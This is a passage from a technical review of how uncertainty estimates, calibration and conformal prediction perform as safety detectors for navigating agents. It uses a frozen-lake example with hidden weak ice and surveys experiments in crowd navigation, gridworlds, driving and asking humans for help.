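where p̄ is the average of the probabilities under Q. Nothing else about Q enters the formula. A learner that is sure a coin is fair and one that thinks it has either two heads or two tails both have p̄ = 50%. Every possible report therefore has the same expected loss for both, and no loss function can reward them for reporting different things. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty appears to require a prior. Gillis and Trappenberg still list sensitivity to the penalty among the weaknesses of evidential networks in 2026.

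### What the methods report on the lake

In the lake example, the learner's view is the same in every episode. After N demonstrations, the share of experts who took lane 1 is typically within √(0.2 × 0.8 / N) of 0.2, which is 0.04 for 100 demonstrations and 0.004 for 10,000. The members of a bootstrapped ensemble will differ by about this much, and so will samples from a well-approximated Bayesian posterior. The members of a plain deep ensemble may not differ at all, even with 100 demonstrations, because they all fit the same frequencies.

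The disagreement therefore reflects only how many demonstrations the learner has had. According to *JUCAL*, epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate. Here, every member eventually gives probability 0.2 to each of the five routes. The total entropy and the average member entropy are then both log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, so the mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is zero, although the lake is as dangerous as before.

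A second lake could look the same but have sound ice everywhere, with experts who choose evenly among the five routes because they don't mind which they take. A learner there would see the same view and the same frequencies. Any method that trains on one response per situation, with the same settings and no other information, must therefore give the same results on both lakes. This applies to ensembles, dropout, epinets and evidential networks. Making the detector more sensitive wouldn't help, because it would raise as many alarms on the harmless lake as on the dangerous one.

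If the fully informed expert is the point of reference, the two lakes should have different splits between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On the dangerous lake, an expert who knows where the weak ice is has an entropy of 1.99 bits, so 1.99 of the 2.32 bits are aleatoric and the other 0.33 are epistemic. On the harmless lake, all 2.32 bits are aleatoric. An ensemble gives the correct split only for the harmless lake.

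### Why more data does not help

Johnson and colleagues call this setting "an extreme example of misspecification". A model is misspecified when it cannot represent the true process. The experts' choices depend on where the weak ice is, but the learner can only represent one set of probabilities for all lakes that look alike. Each ensemble member therefore describes the average lake, and none describes a lake where lane 1 is unsafe.

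When the model is misspecified, the posterior generally concentrates on the available process closest to the truth. Its width measures how clearly the data identify that process, not how far the process is from the truth. After 10,000 demonstrations, the posterior for lane 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.004. On any particular lake, however, the expert's probability of taking lane 1 is either 0 or 0.267. The root-mean-square gap between these values and 0.2 is 0.115, almost thirty times the standard deviation.

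The figure of 0.2 is still a correct forecast of how often experts take lane 1, but a safety detector has to predict how an expert who could see the ice would act on this lake.

The same problem arises when nothing is hidden but the model is too simple. Johnson and colleagues trained several methods on a function with both slow and rapid variation. Given plenty of data, an ensemble and a Gaussian process with an unsuitable prior both became confident in a region they failed to fit. An evidential network made the opposite error and remained uncertain in a region it fitted well.

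### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Recent papers give reasons to doubt that these methods can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, even in ordinary tasks. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites two 2024 studies that question whether the two can be cleanly separated in large models. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes epistemic collapse, in which epistemic uncertainty vanishes as networks grow and total uncertainty increasingly tracks aleatoric uncertainty. The members of a large ensemble could then disagree little even where they lack training data.

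Other researchers have reduced the overlap. *HybridFlow* (2025) presents a model for predicting numerical values. Its epistemic and aleatoric estimates had the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation among the methods compared on three data sets. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each kind of uncertainty its own parameters and training target. The epistemic part learns from prediction errors that the model could reduce, and the aleatoric part learns from persistent ambiguity in the labels. This substantially lowered the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse.

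A low correlation shows that the two estimates vary independently, but they may still not measure what their names suggest. On the lake, the experts' varied routes would look like persistent ambiguity, so the second method would probably count the effect of the hidden ice as aleatoric. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) defines the goal more precisely by dividing the expected loss into a part that would remain if the learner knew the true distribution and a part that comes from its imperfect knowledge. In practice the true distribution is unknown, so the paper's measures use the learner's distribution over possible distributions, and they will leave out the hazard if that distribution does.

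### A model that includes the hazard

A Bayesian can reply that these problems come from the model, not from Bayesian reasoning. A different model could define θ as the lane with weak ice, give each of the four lanes a prior probability of 25%, and assume that experts avoid lane θ. This model gives a 25% risk for each lane and 0% for the shore path. Unlike the ensemble's disagreement, the risk for each lane does not shrink as demonstrations accumulate. Replacing the network weights with θ in the entropy split gives the correct mutual information, 0.33 bits.

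The reply is right, but the remedy requires the designer to know about the hazard in advance and include it as a variable. A model of weak ice, for example, would not detect the risk of a falling branch.

The designer also has to supply the probabilities. Demonstrations alone cannot confirm that one lane in four is unsafe, because they fit the harmless lake equally well. The 25% has to come from the prior or from other evidence, such as lakes where the weak ice is visible. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) object in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that a poorly chosen prior can bias a Bayesian model for a long time. In the lake example, more demonstrations of the same kind would never correct that bias.

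Finally, the agent must be able to update its beliefs. This is easy with four possible positions, but if each of 36 squares might be weak, independently of the others, there are 2³⁶ possible maps, or about 69 billion. Exact updating soon becomes impractical unless the hazards have a simple structure that the agent can exploit.

Manchingal and colleagues accept that Bayesian models with several layers of priors can represent this kind of ignorance, but consider them too computationally demanding for complex or open-ended settings. They prefer methods that output a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such a set could describe the lake well, with the expert's probability of taking lane 1 ranging from 0 to 0.267. On the harmless lake, though, the probability is exactly 0.2, and a network that learned its sets from single demonstrations could not determine which description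 applied.

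## Calibration and conformal prediction

Ensembles estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models. Calibration and conformal prediction instead compare a trained model's outputs with held-out data, which are recorded cases not used in training. Calibration methods adjust the model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. Conformal prediction turns the outputs into sets of responses that contain the actual response at a chosen rate. Engineers can add either method to a trained network. In the lake example, both methods work as intended but fail to detect the weak ice.

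### First-order calibration

Johnson and colleagues define calibration with a grouping function Φ, which sorts inputs into groups that the model treats alike. A model is first-order calibrated if there is some Φ for which

p̂(y | x) = E[p(y | X) | Φ(X) = Φ(x)],

where p̂ is the model's prediction, p is the true response distribution and the average runs over all inputs X in the same group as x. The prediction has to match the group's average, which may differ from the true probability for x. A model can therefore ignore most of its input and still be calibrated. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly frequency of rain every morning is one example.

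Johnson and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, or the model may be unable to distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. Suppose one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and both are equally common. The prediction is calibrated in both cases, but in the second it differs from each coin's true probability by 40 percentage points. The grouping loss is the error that comes from averaging over inputs with different true probabilities.

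*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives an example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% cancer risk to a group of people. Everyone in one subgroup has cancer, but only 20% of another subgroup do, so 60% is wrong for both.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence, the probability given to the predicted response, and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighting each group by its share of all predictions.

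Suppose that 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those 60 are correct. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6, and 24 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Temperature scaling is the most popular correction. A network computes a raw score zₖ, called a logit, for each response k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by a single number T:

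pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With T = 1, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With T = 2, they give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The designer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data, without changing the network's weights.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were often overconfident and that temperature scaling, a simple correction, worked surprisingly well. For one image classifier with 100 categories, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53% to 1.26%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes which response ranks first.

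Mattei and Loureiro also point out a danger relevant to failure-free training. If the model makes no mistakes on the held-out data, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so fitting T pushes every prediction towards certainty. If a harm detector rates every held-out action as probably safe, and all of them were safe, temperature scaling would drive all its risk estimates towards zero. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this, but the data still contain no information about how often harm occurs.

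*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies the same idea to robots. A calibrated robot policy completes 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. The paper finds miscalibration in practice, and one remedy it proposes is a form of Platt scaling, which fits both a scale and an offset.

### Perfect calibration on the lake

The lake learner gives each of the five routes a probability of 0.2, and experts take each route in 20% of episodes, so its calibration error is zero. It also meets the strictest definition of calibration that Perez-Lebel and colleagues list, which requires all five probabilities to match the frequencies at once. The learner still crosses weak ice in 20% of episodes.

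Temperature scaling cannot separate a lane from the shore path, because equal probabilities stay equal at every temperature. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss in this situation is the same for every T, so the held-out data cannot be used to choose T. A method that adjusted each route separately could in principle lower the lanes' probabilities and raise the shore path's, but the held-out data would not support that change either, since 0.2 is already the correct frequency for all five routes.

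The expected score of a prediction splits into three parts:

expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The irreducible loss is the aleatoric part. For the squared error of a yes-or-no prediction, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs that get the same prediction. The table applies this to the coins and to predicting whether an expert will take a given route.

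| Prediction | Expected score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% heads, fair coin | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 50% heads, coins of 90% and 10% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| 20% for the shore path | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 20% for a lane | 0.160 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

A lane and the shore path have the same expected score and calibration loss, both of which can be measured from held-out responses. They differ only in how the rest of the score divides. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes that recalibration cannot directly reduce the grouping loss unless it also helps the model tell cases apart.

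Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate part of the grouping loss. They take cases with the same score, split them by visible features and compare the frequencies. If a group rated at 70% splits into equal halves with frequencies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss for that group is at least 0.01. They found such losses in widely used image and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data. But the method gives only a lower bound, and on the lake that bound is zero because no visible feature is related to the weak ice. A safety detector needs an upper bound, which Johnson and colleagues describe as difficult to obtain.

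A well-calibrated model can still have most of its avoidable error. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested 45 saved versions of language models and found that recalibration lowered their log loss by less than 0.34%. The paper shows that in a calibrated model, all of the loss that a better model could remove is epistemic. For the lake learner, this is the 0.33-bit difference between its loss and that of an expert who can see the ice.

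A detector could predict harm instead of the expert's choice, but checking its calibration would require episodes in which the agent hit weak ice, and failure-free training excludes those episodes.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction returns a set of responses and works with any model. Let α be the acceptable error rate, such as 0.1 for a 90% set. The algorithm has four steps:

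1. Train the model on one part of the data and hold out n cases.
2. Give each held-out case a score for how badly the actual response fits the prediction, such as one minus its predicted probability.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, return every response whose score is at most q.

Suppose that q is 0.8 and the model gives an expert at a junction a 70% chance of turning left, 25% of going straight on and 5% of turning right. The scores are 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, so the set contains left and straight on.

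*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a standard proof, based on ranks, that the set contains the actual response with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 held-out cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th-lowest score. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at most q. The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, but a poor model usually produces larger sets.

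On the lake, every route has a score of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so q is also 0.8 and the set contains all five routes. A fixed set of four would cover only 80% of the experts' choices, which is too few to meet the target. The full set always contains the route the expert takes, but it also contains the unsafe lane and doesn't show which routes are safe. With an 80% target, leaving out the shore path would satisfy the guarantee just as well as leaving out a lane.

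A model that observed the ice would assign scores of 0.733 to the safe lanes, 0.8 to the shore path and 1 to the unsafe lane. With enough held-out cases, its 90% prediction set would almost certainly exclude the unsafe lane. Conformal prediction can therefore rule out a dangerous route when the model's observations contain enough information to identify it.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

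Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs. Suppose a robot makes 95% of its decisions in open corridors and 5% at blind corners. If its prediction sets always contained the correct answer in corridors and never did at corners, their coverage would be 95%, above a 90% target.

Conditional coverage would require 90% coverage at every input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. According to *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the only exceptions are degenerate sets, such as those containing every possible response. A designer who knows that blind corners are a problem can collect held-out cases there and set a separate threshold for them. This would not help on the lake, because the five-route set already contains the expert's choice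 wherever the weak ice lies.

### What one response per input cannot reveal

A detector might try to compute an interval for the true probability of a response instead of listing responses. If it could show that an expert who sees the ice takes lane 1 with probability close to 0.2, it could rule out zero and declare the lane safe. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asks whether data with one yes-or-no response per input can support such an interval without assumptions about how the responses are generated.

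Barber proves that if no input ever repeats, any method whose intervals contain the true probability 90% of the time, whatever process generates the data, must also produce intervals that contain the response itself, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. For example, in one process every input has a 50% chance of a "yes", and in a second process a coin toss has permanently fixed the response to each input in advance. In the second process the true probability equals the response, so an interval that contains the true probability also contains the response. The data from the two processes look identical because no input is seen twice, so the method's intervals must contain the response just as often in the first process.

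Barber also derives a minimum average width for the intervals. At 90% confidence, the minimum is 0.9 when the true probability is always 0.5, and 0.75 when the true probability is always 0.2. The minimum is the same for any sample size.

Suppose that lakes differ in small details, so that no situation recurs. On the harmless lake, where every lane is safe, experts avoid lane 1 in 80% of episodes, and the interval may miss the response in at most 10%. The interval can therefore exclude zero in at most 0.1 / 0.8 = 12.5% of episodes, so the detector could confirm that lane 1 is safe at most that often.

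Calibration is still possible under Barber's limit, because a frequency averaged over many inputs can be estimated accurately. Assumptions about the process can narrow the intervals, but the guarantee then fails if the assumptions are wrong. Johnson and colleagues avoid the limit by collecting two responses to each input, which is the basis of their second-order calibration.

### Data that shift over time

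Conformal prediction assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines this to mean that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but a robot's data often do not. For example, people may walk faster at rush hour, and they react to the robot.

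*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) accounts for people's reactions to the robot. Prediction errors recorded under one motion plan may not be typical of another, so the method simulates how a crowd would respond to the current plan, measures the prediction errors in that simulation, uses them to revise the plan, and repeats the process. The result depends on how realistically the simulated people behave.

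Adaptive conformal inference, which *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced, instead adjusts its settings as new data arrive. In a version for predicting where pedestrians will walk, the robot draws a circle of radius r around each predicted position and updates it by

r ← r + γ(miss − α),

where miss is 1 if the person ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With r in metres, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, each miss widens the circle by 9 cm and each success shrinks it by 1 cm. These changes balance when there is one miss for every nine successes, which gives the target coverage of 90%.

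This works even when the data shift, but the balance holds only in the long run, and there can be several misses in a row before the circles grow large enough. The robot also has to observe each outcome, so an agent on the lake would have to hit the weak ice to learn of its first error.

### Conformal prediction in crowds

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive conformal inference to help a robot move through crowds. Their simulator places 20 people and a robot in a 12 × 12 m area. A separate model predicts each person's next five positions. For each prediction, the system runs three versions of the update rule with different values of γ and favours those that have recently been most accurate.

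The robot receives the predictions and radii as input. Reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching its goal and penalizes it for collisions. Training also limits how far the robot may intrude, over a whole run, into the space around people and the circles around their next two predicted positions.

The researchers compared this system with two earlier learned ones, SafeCrowdNav and CrowdNav++. They trained each system three times and tested it in 1,250 runs per setting. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

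| Test setting | Conformal system | SafeCrowdNav | CrowdNav++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 96.93 | 89.09 | 86.11 |
| A fifth of people can move at up to 2 m/s | 87.17 | 69.71 | 73.17 |
| Different model of walking | 98.96 | 91.28 | 92.48 |
| People move in groups | 94.13 | 75.73 | 81.84 |

In the training setting, the conformal system collided in 2.93% of runs, compared with 10.91% and 13.81% for the other two. It was more cautious, taking 17.5 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 13.1 and 15.0. The circles contained between 90.2% and 92.3% of actual positions, meeting the 90% target.

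Part of the advantage came from other features of the design, since the same network without the radii and the limit on intrusion already succeeded in 92.67% of runs in the training setting. Adding the radii as input raised this to 94.08%, and adding the limit as well raised it to 96.93%. With people in groups, the success rates were 71.07%, 83.12% and 94.13%, so handling uncertainty mattered most when the crowd behaved in an unfamiliar way.

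Adaptive circles could not make up for every change in people's behavior. In the main experiments, the simulated people ignored the robot. When Yao and colleagues instead trained the robot among people who stepped out of its way and tested it among people who did not, the robot collided in 49.52% of runs. The update rule can correct the size of the circles, but it does not retrain the robot to stop relying on others to move.

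The system also draws circles only around people the robot has detected. A pedestrian behind a parked van has no predicted position, so the system can't measure a prediction error or draw a circle for the robot to avoid. Yao and colleagues tested the system on a real robot and list missed detections among its limitations. They propose adding cameras and better sensors, which could reduce missed detections but would still not reveal someone completely out of view.

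## Standard methods tested on navigating agents

Since 2018, researchers have tested ensembles, dropout and simpler confidence scores on agents that move through simulated crowds, mazes, video games and traffic. These methods prevented many accidents when the agent saw something unfamiliar, but did worse when the danger was out of view or did not look unusual. Most of the agents learned by trial and error in a simulator, so their training included failures.

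### Unfamiliar pedestrians and obstacles

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, trained a simulated vehicle to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian. The vehicle observed the pedestrian's position, velocity and size, but not where the pedestrian intended to go. It had 11 possible headings, and an ensemble of five networks predicted the probability that each would end in a collision. The networks learned from simulated runs with a label for whether the vehicle had crashed, so failures were in the training data. The researchers combined bootstrapping with dropout, running each network 20 times. The resulting 100 predictions took about 32 milliseconds per step. The vehicle then took the heading with the lowest cost:

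cost = 200 · variance + 25 · mean collision probability + 2 · time to goal

The variance term steers the vehicle away from headings on which the predictions disagree, even when their average is low.

Under training conditions, the variance summed over all headings averaged 0.363. It rose to 0.82 when the researchers added sensor noise, 1.37 when they hid the pedestrian's velocity, 1.93 when a fifth of the observations were missing, and 2.41 when they hid the pedestrian's position. The vehicle had fewer collisions than a version without the variance term in all these tests except the one with missing observations, where the two did about equally well.

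Lütjens and colleagues trained their agent among pedestrians who helped to avoid collisions by moving aside. When they replaced these with pedestrians who did not, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They give two possible explanations: dropout tends to be overconfident, and cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line while still far away, so the observations contained nothing new. Whether a pedestrian will give way is part of the hidden state, and the agent can observe it only once the pedestrian is already close. The same change in behaviour caused collisions in almost half of the runs when Yao and colleagues tested their conformal system seven years later.

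Obstacles of an unfamiliar type are easier to detect. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (2023), Eilers, Burton and colleagues trained an ensemble in a 10 × 10 gridworld with ten obstacles, then added an obstacle of a type not seen in training. Each member of the ensemble votes for a move, and a split vote raises an alarm. The agent hit the new obstacle in 4.16% of cases without the alarm system and 0.39% with it, assuming that the agent always found another way round after an alarm. False alarms occurred in 11.5% of cases.

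Ensemble members can also disagree when there is no danger. If the goal lies diagonally ahead, going up and going right are equally good, so well-trained members may split their votes. Eilers and colleagues corrected for this by replacing the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one, repeating the vote and subtracting the disagreement that remained. Missed hazards fell to 0.25%, with 11.2% false alarms. But the correction works only if the unfamiliar obstacle has already been identified, which the researchers did themselves in this experiment.

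*Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues, 2024) compared dropout with an ensemble of 20 networks on a simulated robot that moves among people. The robot observed people's positions, velocities and sizes, but not their destinations, preferred speeds or desired personal space. It learned by trial and error around a single person, with a reward that accounted for collisions and discomfort. The tests then added noise, faster walkers or more people.

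The alarm went off if the uncertainty exceeded a threshold while a person was close and the robot was not yet moving away. A conventional collision-avoidance program then took over and treated each person as 1.5 times their actual size. The table gives the percentage of collisions that this prevented.

| Change from training | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the observations | 100 | 79 |
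| Noise in the robot's movements | 6 | 0 |
| Faster people | 56 | 16 |
| More people | 81 | 59 |

Dropout did better than ensembles in every row, although ensembles usually perform better on standard benchmarks. Its uncertainty rose much more steeply as conditions changed, making it easier to separate risky moments from ordinary ones. This depended on switching off half of the units during the tests, compared with a tenth in training, and Flögel and colleagues stress that the rate has to be right. They also set the thresholds by hand after studying how the uncertainty responded to these same kinds of change, so the results may overstate how well both methods work. Neither method helped much with noise in the robot's movements, perhaps because the fallback program's movements were just as noisy.

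### Dangers that unfold over several steps

An alarm is useful only if it comes while the agent can still avoid the danger. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two kinds of game. The simpler was a 5 × 5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. In one version the agent saw the whole map, and in the other it had a 3 × 3 view and uncovered the map as it moved. The agent lost a point for entering the lava and gained one for reaching the goal, so it experienced failures throughout training.

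An agent using a single network still walked into lava on new maps, even after training on 1,000 others. Averaging nine networks' estimates of each move's value reduced these accidents considerably. So did adding a blocker, a separate classifier trained on recorded moves to predict which ones led into lava. The blocker vetoed the agent's preferred move if the predicted danger was too high, then checked the next best. After training on more than 100 maps, however, the agent reached fewer goals with the blocker than without it, possibly because the blocker vetoed too many safe moves.

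The narrow 3 × 3 view covers every neighbouring cell, so the agent could see lava before stepping on it. The experiment therefore did not test hidden hazards. The agent often could not see the goal, but accidents were about as common with the full map as with the narrow view.

The harder game was a simplified version of CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Neither taking a vote among the five nor averaging their choices significantly reduced falls on new levels. They suspect that timing explains the difference from the grid, where a bad move puts the agent in lava immediately. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava a few steps later.

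They then used the ensemble to predict falls instead of preventing them. Each agent estimates the total reward it can still expect, and the alarm score combines the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five estimates:

U = αμ + βσ,

where α and β are adjustable weights. After training on only 10 levels, including σ clearly improved predictions of a fall at the next step. It helped less for falls up to ten steps ahead, and less after training on more levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such predictions to call a human. But nothing can prevent the fall once the agent is in the air, so a call one step before the landing would usually come too late. The call has to come before the jump, and over that longer interval the score was less reliable.

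### Hidden state in mazes and traffic

In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023), the hidden state is the agent's own location in a maze. The agent, HULA, sees only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it. Several places in the maze look identical, so the same move can lead to the goal from one and into a wall from another. An expert who sees the whole maze can supply the right move, but only when the agent asks.

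HULA asks when the variance of its return is high. The return R is the total reward from the current step onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Since R equals the next reward r plus γ times the return R′ from the following step,

E[R²] = r² + 2γ · r · E[R′] + γ² · E[R′²].

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the expected return recursively. HULA uses the same recursion to learn the expected squared return, and then calculates the variance of the return as Var(R) = E[R²] − E[R]². It needs no expert during training, although it learns from its own failed runs.

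In the ambiguous maze, four of the five states with the highest estimated variance were also in the true top five, and seven of the top ten were in the true top ten. Singi and colleagues compared HULA with an agent that could call the expert during training and was penalized for each call. With a budget of more than two and up to eight calls, HULA earned more reward in the ambiguous maze. With a larger budget, the two performed about equally well. In simpler mazes where the agents knew their location, training each version of the penalized agent took about 70,000 expert calls. That agent did better than HULA in one of those mazes because it learned to take a risky shortcut where it could rely on the expert's help, while HULA took a longer route.

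Return variance can detect a hidden hazard because it measures the spread of actual outcomes rather than disagreement between models. Suppose an agent on the lake earns 20 for crossing safely and −100 for hitting weak ice, and each lane has a 0.25 chance of weak ice. A lane's average return is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10 and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 × 120² = 2,700, while the shore path has a variance of zero. The members of an ensemble that estimated only the average return would still agree on −10. However, the agent can learn the variance only by falling through the ice during training.

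Variance is also an imperfect measure of danger. If a lane were unsafe every time, its return would always be −100 and its variance zero, so HULA would not ask for help there. Harmless variation in the reward would make it ask for help unnecessarily.

In Haklidir's driving experiments, the ensemble of five models determined how closely a learner followed a teacher that could see every vehicle. More disagreement among the models meant stronger guidance. In the hardest setting, each nearby vehicle had a 50% chance of vanishing from the learner's observation at every step. The simulator recorded a missing vehicle as zeros, both in the models' input and in the observation they had to predict. The models therefore had little to predict about missing vehicles and soon agreed, so guidance fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps.

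A fixed schedule that steadily reduced the guidance, without an ensemble, earned an average reward of 116.5 in this setting, compared with 105.6 for constant guidance and 89.2 for the ensemble version. This ranking could change because each method had only three training runs, but the agreement results from the design, regardless of the ranking.

Haklidir proposes training the models to predict the full state, including the vehicles the learner can't see, but has not tested this. It may not be enough, because with plenty of data all five models would learn the same average position for a missing vehicle and could agree again, unless each also predicted how far the real position might be from that average. The simulator chose again which vehicles to hide at every step, so most reappeared quickly, whereas a car behind a parked truck can stay out of view for much longer.

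### What an alarm triggers

Stopping is the simplest response. When the blocker in the lava experiments rejected every move, it ended the run, and Kenton and colleagues counted running out of time as an acceptable failure. Stopping would suit a warehouse robot but not a car on a motorway, where Lütjens and colleagues point out that slowing down or stopping can itself be dangerous. They also object that suddenly switching to a safety program makes driving uncomfortable and unpredictable, so their vehicle has no separate alarm. Uncertainty is instead one of the penalties it applies to each possible heading, which leads it to give an unfamiliar pedestrian more room well before an emergency.

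A fallback program takes over from the agent for a few steps. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, applied this to robot arms that learn by trial and error, which is manipulation rather than navigation, but the switching rule would work for either. For each proposed action, an evidential network outputs four numbers. One of them, m, gives the risk of a future safety violation. The other three, ν, α and β, describe the evidence behind that estimate, and the epistemic uncertainty is

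β / (ν(α − 1)).

A recovery action replaces the proposed one if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. For plugging in a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. The recovery program was trained on 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm away from a near-failure.

The researchers trained each system on the real robot in three separate three-hour sessions. SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per session and ended with a success rate of 83%. Uncertainty improved its decisions about when to intervene, since the same system averaged 32 unsafe events and ended with a 66% success rate when it used only the risk threshold. An older type of risk predictor with the same recovery program averaged 35 unsafe events and ended with a 68% success rate.

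Shithil and Liu also tested how well SEVI could tell safe runs from unsafe ones after they rearranged the cables and added distracting objects. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs it flagged and the share of safe runs it let through, was 74%, compared with 64% for an ensemble and 58% for dropout. The ensemble beat dropout here but did worse than dropout among pedestrians, so neither is reliably better. SEVI was also faster than the ensemble, taking 2.6 milliseconds per decision instead of 8.2. But it flagged only 57% of the unsafe runs, and it has no formal guarantee.

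SEVI needs examples of failure because it learns risk from labelled violations, and the researchers set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Its uncertainty shrank steadily as they added training runs from the same region. If a hazard stays hidden however many runs the robot completes, any warning would therefore have to come from the risk estimate, which depends on labelled violations.

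### Asking for help

Asking a person for help makes sense when the person can see or work out something the agent can't. But each request interrupts the person's other work, and a late request may come when nothing can be done. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, studied this with robots that explore tunnel-like spaces and a remote operator who can suggest where to go next. A common approach is to send requests by a fixed rule. Their rule sent one if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

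Their alternative learns from 134 recorded missions when a request for help is likely to be useful. The network decides whether to request help and also predicts how much progress the robot would make with and without it. In simulation and in a study with real operators, the learned rule improved exploration and reduced unnecessary requests, and it helped novice operators without hindering experienced ones. However, the robots were mostly in danger of getting stuck, and a rule that waits for 12 seconds without movement would not keep an agent out of lava.

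An agent may also have to decide when to ask before it has ever met the expert. In Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, this is the central problem. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, covers 19 environments: three gridworlds, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. It works as follows:

1. A novice learns one set of tasks well. An expert is good at a different, usually harder set, which serves as the test.
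2. A learning method proposes rules for deciding, at each step, whether the novice or the expert should act. It has no access to the expert or the test tasks.
3. To choose among these rules, the researchers simulate the test on the training tasks. The novice plays the part of the expert, and a weaker version of the novice, with less training, plays the novice.
4. The best rule then runs on the test tasks with the real novice and expert.

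Each step taken by the expert incurs a penalty of α · R̄, where R̄ is the average reward the expert earns per step on the test tasks and α is between 0 and 1. An expert that earns 10 points in 50 steps has R̄ = 0.2, so with α = 0.5 the penalty is 0.1 points per step. With α = 1, leaving everything to the expert earns about zero. The final score combines the results for several values of α because users will differ in how much they mind asking for help.

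Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods. Confidence methods trigger a request for help when no action stands out in the novice's action probabilities or in the raw scores used to compute them. Novelty detection triggers a request when the observation or the novice's internal features are far from those seen in training. The simplest method triggers requests at random, with a frequency chosen in the simulated test.

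No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence methods significantly outperformed novelty detection in 10 environments, mostly video games and robot-arm tasks. This is evidence that an elaborate detector of unfamiliar inputs is not always safer than a simple confidence score.

To estimate the best achievable result, the researchers trained a rule by reinforcement learning with full access to the expert and the test tasks. Other methods came close to it in only three environments. One was LavaGap, a gridworld with deadly lava, where both a confidence score and a novelty detector did well. The novice had trained on a smaller LavaGap grid, so it had already encountered lava. The difference was largest in the robot-arm tasks, where even the weakest version of the rule scored 13.7% to 40.3% higher than the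 best method without that access.

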